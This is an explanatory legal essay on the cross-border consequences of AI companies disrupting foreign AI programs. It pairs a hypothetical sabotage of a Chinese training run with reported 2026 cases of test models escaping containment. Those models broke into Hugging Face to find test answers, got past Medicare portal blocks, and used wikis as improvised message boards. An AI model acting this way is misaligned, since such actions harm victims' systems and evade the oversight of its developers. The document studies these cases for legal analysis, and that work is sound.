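# Cross-border consequences when a company disrupts a foreign AI program

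## A worked scenario and the legal terms it needs

Companies that build artificial intelligence compete across borders, and governments, above all those of the United States and China, treat the outcome as a question of national power. A company can set back a foreign rival by shutting it out of the company's services, or by breaking into the rival's systems and sabotaging its work. The consequences for the company, its staff and its government depend on three bodies of law that developed separately: criminal law, trade and sanctions law, and the international law that governs relations between states.

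No company is publicly known to have deliberately attacked a foreign AI program. The nearest known events are accidents. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken into real companies. The scenario in this section is therefore invented.

Suppose that an American AI company corrupts a training run at a Chinese lab. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and it can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The lab notices late, throws the result away and starts again, having lost six weeks and 300 million dollars of computing. Nobody gets hurt, and every machine in the data centre still works. Both figures are fictitious. Call the United States the host state, since the company operates from there, and China the target state. The story has three versions:

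- The company acts alone, and its government knows nothing (the lone version).
- Officials know of the plan and do not stop it (the tolerated version).
- Officials direct the operation in writing (the directed version).

The traces on the lab's machines could look identical in all three versions. The versions differ in what officials in Washington knew and wrote down, which Chinese investigators may never see. The directed version has some basis in real policy. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme to vet private companies for cyber surveillance and disruption abroad, although its targets are foreign criminal organisations (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*).

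### Four separate questions

Whether China can prosecute the people who did it depends on Chinese criminal law and how far China may extend it. In a 2021 statement on sovereignty in cyberspace, China claimed "necessary and reasonable" jurisdiction over activities abroad that have a genuine and substantial connection to China. Ruining a computation inside China would surely qualify. Whether the engineer had a letter from the government matters much less here, because the engineer broke in either way.

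China can punish the company commercially without a conviction or any link to the US government. Its domestic laws set their own conditions for when ministries can bar a foreign company from trade, freeze its assets or refuse its staff entry.

The law of state responsibility determines whether the United States, as the host state, must answer for the damage, and the answer depends almost entirely on which of the three versions applies. The last term is aggression, which concerns armed force by one state against another. Leaders who order it can also be criminally liable.

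A yes to one question does not imply a yes to another. The main text on state responsibility expressly leaves the guilt of individuals under international law to other rules. CCDCOE's *Attribution*, part of an online legal toolkit from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, includes a national statement in which Germany makes a related point. Germany says that when the European Union sanctions a person or company over a cyber operation, this does not mean Germany attributes the conduct to a state, and that a domestic court's criteria need not match the international ones. So in the version where the company acts alone, China could convict the engineers and blacklist the company even though the United States had broken no rule.

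### When a company's act counts as its government's

State responsibility arises from an *internationally wrongful act*. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted the rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually known as the Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. States and courts largely accept the Articles as a record of binding custom, though the text is not a treaty.

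"Attribution" has a technical and a legal meaning, which are easy to confuse. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), a group of Chinese and European lawyers, distinguish them in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*. Technical attribution uses forensic work to identify where an operation came from, its methods and the infrastructure it used. Legal attribution is the rule-based finding that a person's or group's conduct counts as the conduct of a state. The paper also describes political attribution, a public accusation that has no legal force of its own. Investigators who trace the corrupted run to the American company have completed the technical attribution, but they have not shown that the company's conduct counts as that of the United States.

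A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as an army or an intelligence agency, and of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. An ordinary AI company is neither. Its conduct is attributed to the state if it acted on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control, and the written order in the directed version is a very clear example. Without such an order, courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. The International Court of Justice requires effective control of the specific operation, while the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups.

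In the lone version, the state can also become responsible after the fact. Under Article 11, a state takes on private conduct if it "acknowledges and adopts" that conduct as its own. A president who announced that the sabotage was American policy would probably meet that test. Whether praise alone would is more doubtful, although Ireland, in another statement that the CCDCOE reproduces, suggests that support, approval or even acquiescence may be evidence of adoption.

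In the tolerated version, officials know about the plan but do not order it, so the sabotage remains the company's act. But their inaction is the state's own conduct, and it is wrongful if the state had a duty to act. This duty, called *due diligence*, requires a state to take feasible steps against harm to other states from its territory. China includes it among the obligations of sovereignty and words it broadly, to cover cyber activity that undermines another state's national security or interests. The United States, in a statement to a UN expert group reprinted in CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2021)*, found too little state practice to support a general legal duty, but accepted that a state must take reasonable steps once it is notified of harmful activity. The statement leaves open whether officials who found out by themselves count as notified.

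Other states have not settled the question either. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter on the UN cybersecurity talks of 2021 to 2025, records that delegations could not agree whether due diligence is binding at all. The United States also has a similar complaint of its own. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese firms of extracting the capabilities of American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This amounts to alleging that China tolerated the extraction. A strong duty of due diligence would therefore support the US complaint against China, but it would weaken the US position in the scenario.

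States also disagree about proof. The United States maintains that an injured state judges the facts for itself, needs reasonable grounds rather than certainty, and may keep its evidence secret. Russia and Iran said at the UN talks that nobody should hold a state responsible without technical evidence. But a state that retaliates by breaking its own obligations commits a wrongful act itself if the other state was not responsible.

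### Which obligation the sabotage would breach

A state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The Articles do not list those obligations. The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) explains that the Articles cover only what follows when a state breaks some other rule. Anyone claiming that the state acted wrongfully in the directed version must therefore identify the rule it broke.

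China would invoke *sovereignty*, a state's authority over its own territory and the people, activities and infrastructure there, free from outside interference. In 2021 it stated that sovereignty is a binding rule and that unauthorised penetration of networks in another state's territory can violate it. France has a similar test, under which any unauthorised penetration by a state is enough, according to the CCDCOE. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands follow the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of cyber law, and require more than entry. The United States is the most permissive of these states. It holds that a remote operation on computers abroad is not unlawful in itself, most clearly when its effects are trivial or nil. Because a loss of 300 million dollars is not trivial, the directed version could be a violation even on the American view. An American lawyer would have room to dispute that,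 while a French or Chinese lawyer would consider the entry alone a violation.

The disruption might also break the rule against *intervention*, which forbids one state to coerce another in matters that the other may decide freely, such as its elections and its choice of political system. In *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute post based on a chapter in a 2024 book, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data behind China's AI development. Their case is very close to the directed version of the scenario. They think that whether such an operation is coercive depends on its intended outcome. It may be coercive if it is meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, but a narrower operation may not be. They conclude that some sabotage of this kind would break no rule of international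 law, though they say they do not advocate it.

Their conclusion depends on there being no rule against cyber sabotage as such, which China disputes. China has also laid a basis for claiming unlawful intervention. In *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs asserts every country's right to choose its own path of AI development. Whether one private lab's training run is part of that national choice is debatable. The case would be stronger for a run carried out for a state programme.

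### Countermeasures and retorsion

If the United States has committed a wrongful act, it owes China full reparation. Compensation covers any financially assessable damage, including proven lost profits, so in the directed version the United States might owe more than the 300 million dollars once the lab adds its losses from the six-week delay.

To press for this, China could take *countermeasures*, which are otherwise unlawful acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that an injured state may commit to make the wrongdoer comply. Countermeasures may target only the responsible state, must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force. China would first have to call on the United States to meet its obligations. It would then have to give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it had to act urgently to preserve its rights. In the lone version, China could not take countermeasures,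 because the United States has committed no wrongful act.

China's right to take countermeasures could depend on when the sabotage ended. Under the Articles, a state may continue countermeasures after the wrongful act ends to obtain reparation, unless the dispute is before a court or tribunal with power to bind both sides. The United States takes the stricter view that countermeasures must cease once the wrongful act has ceased. Sabotage of a training run may well be over before anybody notices it. China would then have little basis for countermeasures under the American view, but under the Articles it could use them until the United States made reparation.

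*Retorsion* is much easier to use because it is an unfriendly but lawful act that requires no earlier wrong by anyone. The CCDCOE gives trade embargoes and limits on diplomatic relations as examples. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* adds visa restrictions and controls on imports or exports, unless the state has specifically bound itself not to impose them. China could resort to retorsion in every version of the scenario.

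Officials and journalists use "countermeasures" for both retorsion and countermeasures in the legal sense. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports a Chinese warning of "countermeasures" if America tries to constrain China's AI models. If the American constraint is lawful, a lawyer would expect the response to be retorsion.

### Force, armed attack and aggression

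Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. To judge whether a cyber operation counts as force, the United States considers death, injury and physical destruction, and asks whether the damage resembles that of a bomb or missile. The scenario involves no such damage. Corn and Jensen likewise think corrupting training data is unlikely to amount to force. However, states have not agreed on a threshold. Brazil, the Netherlands, Britain and Finland wanted the final report of the UN talks to include language on the threshold, but Israel and Russia resisted.

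An *armed attack* permits a state to defend itself by force under Article 51 of the Charter. The International Court of Justice holds that only the gravest uses of force qualify, so a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States applies the same test to a use of force and an armed attack. It also holds that the right of self-defence exists against private attackers. If the company had killed people by wrecking a power station, China could cite American doctrine to justify a forcible response, even in the version where the company acted alone.

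*Aggression*, as the UN defined it in 1974, is a state's use of armed force against another state, and it is also a crime for which individual leaders can face trial. The loss of a training run without physical damage most likely does not meet the lower threshold of a use of force, so it would not be aggression, even with a written order. Diplomats use the word more loosely. In its 2026 paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls on countries to oppose "acts of aggression through cyber means" but does not define them. It also condemns sabotage of critical infrastructure, which it lists as including defence science and technology, without mentioning AI labs as such.

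### Disruption without a break-in

A company can also hurt a rival without touching the rival's machines. Much of the current friction concerns distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic, an American developer, accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic had new defences by October, and early evidence in its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that distillers harvested 90 to 99 percent less data as a result.

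Such a loss could harm a lab that relied on this material as much as a spoiled training run would, but the two are legally very different. A company may normally refuse service or withhold supplies such as chips unless a contract, statute or treaty requires it to deal. Entering someone else's system without permission and damaging what is there is normally a crime, whatever the motive.

One borderline practice is altering a model's answers without telling the user. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the American agencies behind the September advisory want developers to do this subtly when they are highly confident that a request is malicious distillation. A rival that trains on those answers is training on degraded data, much as in the scenario. But the company has changed only its own output on its own servers, and the rival took that output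 in breach of the terms. The CCDCOE counts decoy systems on one's own network, and the slowing of hostile operations, as retorsion when states use them. That favours treating altered answers as lawful, though a court might still ask whether the purpose was to protect the service or to damage the customer. The official advice also blurs the distinction between the three versions of the scenario, because a company that follows a recommendation has not been instructed by its government but is no longer acting without the government's knowledge.

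China may retaliate whether or not the disruption was lawful, because retorsion does not require a prior wrong. In its 2026 position paper, China complains of deliberately severed supply chains as well as cyberattacks. If an American company merely closes accounts or stops deliveries, China has no ground to demand compensation from the US government, but the company may still lose its Chinese customers and suppliers.

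## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: AI models break into another company

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform developers use to share models and datasets. This is the closest known event to the version of the scenario in which a company acts alone and its government knows nothing. The big difference is that nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the break-in. Both companies are American, so the case caused no dispute between states. But OpenAI's models also got into systems abroad that year, and the Australian government reacted.

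### The break-in and the admission

OpenAI had some warning. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from a test environment meant to contain them, and the tests continued despite an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The attack on Hugging Face followed on the weekend of 11 July. California, which later sued OpenAI, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, as Stanciuc reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). An agent is a model that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself.

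On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and several credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack, but not which model powered that system, and it named no suspect.

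Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that the company never meant to release. Staff had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke in to get them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, accepted this explanation, saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

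Accounts differ on who noticed the activity first. In its July statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering it. Stanciuc writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion. These accounts may be partly compatible, since OpenAI staff could have seen odd behaviour in their test environment without knowing where it had led.

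Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted with OpenAI's much thinner update. OpenAI published its full account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. The report names the unreleased prototype as the main driver of the incident. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. CyberScoop reported that the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI had therefore been running its models in an unusually dangerous configuration, in an environment that some of its staff had already seen leak.

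### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

State governments acted first. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had violated state consumer protection law, Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

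The first known lawsuit came from a small legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), rather than from Hugging Face or a government. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer crime statute, which also allows civil claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to do so. To preempt the defense that the agents acted on their own, LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

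California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. He is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major lab faces.

LASST has a harder case than Bonta on OpenAI's state of mind. The January law removes one defence, but it does not obviously establish the knowledge that the computer crime statute requires, and a court could find that nobody at OpenAI knew of this break-in while it was happening. The warnings of May and June help only partly, because staff could know that their models can reach the internet without knowing that the models were inside another company. Bonta avoids most of this difficulty by arguing that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, since neither claim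 requires anyone to have wanted or noticed the intrusion.

As of early December 2026, no criminal charge or settlement over the Hugging Face break-in was publicly known. In July, The Record could not determine whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face has worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and OpenAI has given it access to models to strengthen its defences.

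### Five days without a culprit

Between 16 and 21 July, Hugging Face knew a great deal about the break-in but had not identified who was responsible. Its investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events. They used their own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity, which took hours instead of the usual days.

Technical attribution is ordinarily difficult because investigators have to get from traces on a machine to the software that left them, and then to the people who ran it. Hugging Face got only partway. It considered whether the software was a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Neither was correct, because the developer itself was running the models with their refusals reduced.

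Identifying the model used in the intrusion might not have identified who was responsible. Hugging Face did its forensic work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the malicious material. If the intruder had also used GLM-5.2, the evidence would have pointed towards China without showing who was running the model or where. OpenAI's models also relayed some of their activity through somebody else's account on another service, so an investigator tracing it would have reached that account's owner before reaching OpenAI.

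The uncertainty ended because OpenAI had records of its own tests and came forward. A foreign victim in the same position might not have waited for an explanation. Its security services would have seen a large, patient and technically advanced operation by an unknown party, and could reasonably have suspected an intelligence agency. They might have blamed the wrong country, or correctly traced the attack to an American company and assumed that the US government was behind it. The second error would be harder to correct, because the US government would have to prove that it had given no order.

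A state's legal risk in those five days depends on the kind of response it chooses. Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, remains lawful even if the accusation is wrong. A state that takes countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, bears the risk of error, and the International Law Commission's commentary contains no exception for an honest mistake.

A state normally gives notice and offers talks before taking countermeasures, which provides some protection against such mistakes. In this case, waiting even a week would have allowed time for OpenAI's admission. But a government that believes it is under continuing attack by fast-moving software is likely to invoke the exception for urgent measures. Armed retaliation would have been unlawful on almost any view, even against the right culprit, because the intrusion caused no deaths, injuries or physical damage.

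### Other break-ins and the victims abroad

Hugging Face was one of many victims. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The organisations affected in earlier cases include RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

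Other developers had similar accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Staff had told the models that the tests were simulated, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

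Two of the victims that California names were outside the United States. One is DseWiki, a small wiki. In September, after Reuters had reported the hijacking, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Reuters calls the site German, but *OpenAI-Agent knackt Australiens Medicare-Portal* (Cornelißen, 2026) places it in Graz, Austria. Neither German nor Austrian authorities are known to have reacted. The organisations that OpenAI has warned but not named may include other foreign victims.

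The other victim was the Australian government. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI research team had an internal model looking into public spending on medicines. When a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked the model's requests, the model found another way in and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

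Australia did not identify any of this as an attack by OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests. On 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws, and staff at the agency that runs the portal first saw the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

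Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long. OpenAI apologised on 29 September for the breach and its handling of it. On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator that can impose penalties, as McGuirk reports in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

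Charges look unlikely. McGuirk found it unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, and Albanese avoided reporters' questions about it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. The government is instead considering a new offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a model does harm and its developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, who wants to rule out the argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

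This is a real case of a private American company's software entering a foreign government's computers without permission. Australia's public response, an inquiry and new domestic law, was aimed at the company. That fits the legal position, because nothing suggests that US officials knew of the test, let alone ordered the intrusion, so Australia would have had no basis for countermeasures against the United States. Australia is also a close American ally, and Albanese described the direct consequences as minor. China would probably have reacted more strongly to a similar intrusion.

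### If the victim had been Chinese

Suppose that on 11 July the same models had broken into a Chinese platform for sharing AI models while looking for the same test answers. Everything else is the same, including OpenAI's admission ten days later.

A criminal case would be much harder to make than in the scenario of deliberate sabotage. Prosecutors do pursue AI companies across borders, as in the French case against X and xAI, but hacking offences usually require knowledge or intent. An engineer who ran a badly contained test may only have been careless. Australia's proposed offence would cover such carelessness, and China could pass something similar. A company could then be guilty of an accidental break-in if its precautions were poor.

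Intent also matters for the rule against intervention, because a state can hardly coerce another by accident. It matters less for sovereignty. The Articles on State Responsibility contain no general requirement of intent, so whether intent is needed depends on the specific rule at issue. On China's reading of sovereignty, unauthorised penetration can be enough for a violation, so an accidental entry by a state agency might still be one. But OpenAI is not a state agency, and its intentions have no bearing on whether its conduct is legally attributable to a state.

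China could still argue that the United States had failed in its duty as host state to prevent harm from its territory, though the existence of that duty is disputed. The argument would be weak for the July attack, since the intrusion was over before OpenAI's admission. It would be stronger for a later attack, because American officials could hardly claim that another escape was unforeseeable once OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all reported models escaping from tests.

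China could respond with commercial retaliation or retorsion even if it accepted that the break-in was an accident, because neither depends on intent. A claim for compensation from the company could also succeed without proof of intent if the applicable law covered negligence.

China might well not accept the innocent explanation. The intruder took internal datasets and credentials, which a spy would also take. The evidence that the intrusion was innocent is largely OpenAI's own records, and the outsiders who examined them, the security company CrowdStrike and the nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research, were American. Delangue could take OpenAI's word within days, but officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to trust an American company's account of an attack on a Chinese competitor.

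After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. By early December, no use of the channel was publicly known. Either government could use it to warn the other that an intrusion was accidental, before the other had decided who was responsible. But the US government can only pass on what it knows, and in the Australian case OpenAI waited about four weeks after documenting the breach before it told the victim.

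## The French criminal case against X and xAI

Australia is unlikely to prosecute anyone over OpenAI's Medicare breach, but French prosecutors have been pursuing another American AI company for almost two years. Their targets are X, Elon Musk's social network, and xAI, which built the Grok chatbot available on X. The case concerns what the two companies published and how they ran their service, not sabotage of a rival. Still, it shows how much a foreign prosecutor can achieve when a company's leaders and most of the evidence are in the United States.

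### From a complaint to a judicial investigation

The case began in January 2025, when Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, complained that X had changed its algorithm in ways that narrowed the range of opinions users saw. A cybersecurity director in the French civil service filed a similar complaint. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in July 2025 X said it had not complied with French demands for its recommendation algorithm and live data on every post. Prosecutors then widened the case twice because of Grok. In November they added a French-language post in which the chatbot described the Auschwitz gas chambers as disinfection rooms, and in January 2026 they added the sexualised images of real people, including minors, that Grok had been producing for users.

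On 3 February, investigators searched X's Paris office with support from the EU police agency Europol. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. GBH's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices* (2026) reports that prosecutors also called X employees as witnesses for the same week. Musk and Yaccarino did not attend their interviews.

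By then the US Justice Department had refused to help. In a letter seen by the Wall Street Journal, it rejected several French requests, including efforts to compel interviews with Musk and other X executives (Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026)). The prosecutors replied that they knew of no such letter and that the French constitution guarantees an independent judiciary (Sultan and Hummel's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026)).

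On 6 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers, and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under *formal investigation*. French law gives suspects this status when there is serious or consistent evidence against them. It is a step short of being sent to trial. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

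The prosecutors listed nine allegations, all of which X denies:

- complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors
- distributing sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented
- denying crimes against humanity, through Grok
- collecting personal data unlawfully
- processing personal data without proper security
- violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence
- fraudulently extracting data from a data-processing system
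- distorting the operation of such a system
- running a platform that enables illicit transactions

Since May, most developments have taken place outside court. In a book published in September, Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, repeated the call for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026). In October, the French foreign minister accused Musk of orchestrating online harassment of European leaders (Daily Sabah, *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling*, 2026). That accusation may make it harder for prosecutors to persuade Washington that the case is not political. As of early December, no warrant for Musk or Yaccarino was publicly known.

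### Distorting a data-processing system

The allegation closest to AI sabotage is distorting the operation of an automated data-processing system. Article 323-2 of the French Penal Code punishes anyone who hinders or distorts such a system with up to five years in prison and a fine of €150,000, according to course material from Université Paris-Saclay. The other parts of a typical attack fall under Article 323-1, which punishes fraudulently entering or remaining in a system, and Article 323-3, which punishes fraudulently adding, copying, altering or deleting data. When an organised group commits any of these offences, the maximum rises to ten years and €300,000. Investigators can then also use special techniques meant for organised crime, under a provision of the Code of Criminal Procedure that French Business Law reproduces.

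French courts read "system" broadly. In the criminal law course *Droit pénal spécial*, Raschel explains that the term covers machines, software and networks, as long as someone controls the system and others may not modify it without authorisation. A cluster of chips running a training job would easily qualify.

It is less clear that X could commit this offence against itself. Computer crime laws usually protect a system's operator from outsiders, but here the operator is the suspect. In Raschel's account, an offence under Article 323-1 depends on the wishes of whoever controls the system, and X presumably consented to its own algorithm. But Article 323-2 does not contain the word "fraudulently". Prosecutors therefore have some room to argue that an operator can commit the offence by distorting its own service in a way that harms its users, though a court may well reject that argument.

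Sabotage of a training run fits the articles much better. If the lab in the scenario were in Paris instead of China, the American engineers would have entered its system, altered its data and distorted its operation without permission. The executives who ordered this would be accomplices, because French law treats instructions to commit an offence as complicity. The company could be guilty too, but its fine would be at most five times the fine for an individual, or €1.5 million if an organised group committed the offence, which is a tiny fraction of a $300 million loss. The lab could join the criminal case to claim its losses, and the court could confiscate assets or ban the company from certain activities.

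### Five grounds for jurisdiction

The engineers never went to France, so a French court would need some link to them before it could try them. States generally rely on five kinds of link, and several states can have a valid claim to the same case.

A state may prosecute offences committed on its territory. A remote attack takes place in at least two countries, since the engineers type their commands in one and the data changes in another. Under Article 113-2 of the *Code pénal* (2025), France can prosecute if one element of the offence occurs there. France and the United States could therefore both prosecute the engineers. French courts also claim jurisdiction over accomplices abroad when the main offence happened in France, so the executives could be prosecuted there too.

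**Effects on territory.** Some states also claim jurisdiction over acts abroad that cause harm at home, even if no element of the offence took place on their territory. This would matter if the French lab had rented its chips in Norway, because the data would have changed there and only the financial loss would have reached France. Under Article 113-2-1, an offence committed over an electronic network still counts as committed in France if the victim lives or has its registered office there, so the engineers and executives would be in the same position as before.

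**Nationality of the offender.** A state may prosecute its own citizens for what they do abroad. For most offences below the most serious class, France requires that the act also be a crime where it took place. AI companies recruit internationally, so this basis for jurisdiction could apply to a French citizen on the company's staff, though not to an American engineer or executive.

**Nationality of the victim.** France also claims jurisdiction over offences committed abroad against French victims if those offences are punishable by prison. This could cover the engineers and the executives, although territorial jurisdiction would normally make it unnecessary. This basis is more contentious than the others because it can subject people to a foreign law based only on whom they harmed. It may also fail if the lab ran the project through a subsidiary incorporated elsewhere.

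**Protection of the state.** A state may prosecute foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security or essential functions, such as espionage or forging its currency. France counts essential elements of its scientific and economic potential among the nation's fundamental interests. Article 411-9, on sabotage, covers damage to computer systems that is liable to harm those interests, and the maximum sentence is twenty years if the saboteur meant to serve a foreign power or company. A prosecutor could try to apply the article to a failed training run at a leading commercial AI lab, and the engineers and executives accused of causing the failure would then face far heavier penalties than those for ordinary computer crimes.

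X's link to France is different, since French users can see what X and Grok publish. In an old written reply reproduced by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said that French courts have jurisdiction whenever a website's content is accessible in France. That would extend French law to almost anything on the internet, and French courts have since required a closer connection in cases about published statements. X has an office and users in France, so its connection is fairly strong. A sabotage case would not need such a broad theory, because the damage happens to a particular victim on particular machines.

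### From jurisdiction to custody

A state may have jurisdiction over a person it cannot arrest. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. However strong their case, French police therefore cannot arrest Musk in Texas without US permission.

French authorities can wait for a suspect to travel. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, as he got off a plane near Paris. Judges then placed him under formal investigation over criminal activity on Telegram. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, thinks Musk would not have been treated the same way, since Durov is a French citizen while Musk is an American backed by a sympathetic government. That is a political judgment, as a French judge has much the same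 legal power over an American in Paris as over a French citizen. Uren adds that he would not advise Musk to go there.

The risk would extend beyond France if the judges issued an arrest warrant. Under the European arrest warrant, EU countries surrender suspects to each other with few formalities. For listed offences, including computer-related crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, they do not check whether the act is also a crime under their own law. An engineer wanted for sabotaging a Paris lab could be arrested in any EU country and sent to France.

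Prosecutors can search a company's local offices even when its executives stay away. In X's case, the local offices also provided witnesses. X still has a France director, Laurent Buanec, whom a French Senate committee questioned in June, according to Public Sénat's *Zones grises de l’information* (2026). Local staff may have had no part in the decisions under investigation, but they are the people prosecutors can reach. Courts can also freeze or confiscate local property. An AI company without staff, servers or bank accounts in the target state faces much less risk from prosecutors there.

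France needs American cooperation to obtain evidence or reach people in the United States. *Mutual legal assistance* is the procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another, for instance by obtaining records or questioning witnesses. A 1998 treaty obliges France and the United States to help each other in this way, but lets either refuse if a request would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The American refusal hinders the French case but probably won't end it, because many of the posts and images are public. A refusal would do more damage in a sabotage case. Forensic traces in Paris might lead investigators to the company, but the messages showing who ordered the attack would be on its servers in the United States.

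*Extradition* is the surrender of a suspect to another country for trial. It usually requires *dual criminality*, meaning that the act is a crime in both countries, even if they call it by different names. Under the treaty between France and the United States, the offense must carry a possible sentence of at least one year in prison in both countries. The treaty allows the United States to hand over its own citizens but does not require it to. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and American law generally requires one for extradition. Engineers in the original scenario who stayed in the United States would therefore, in practice, be safe from a Chinese court.

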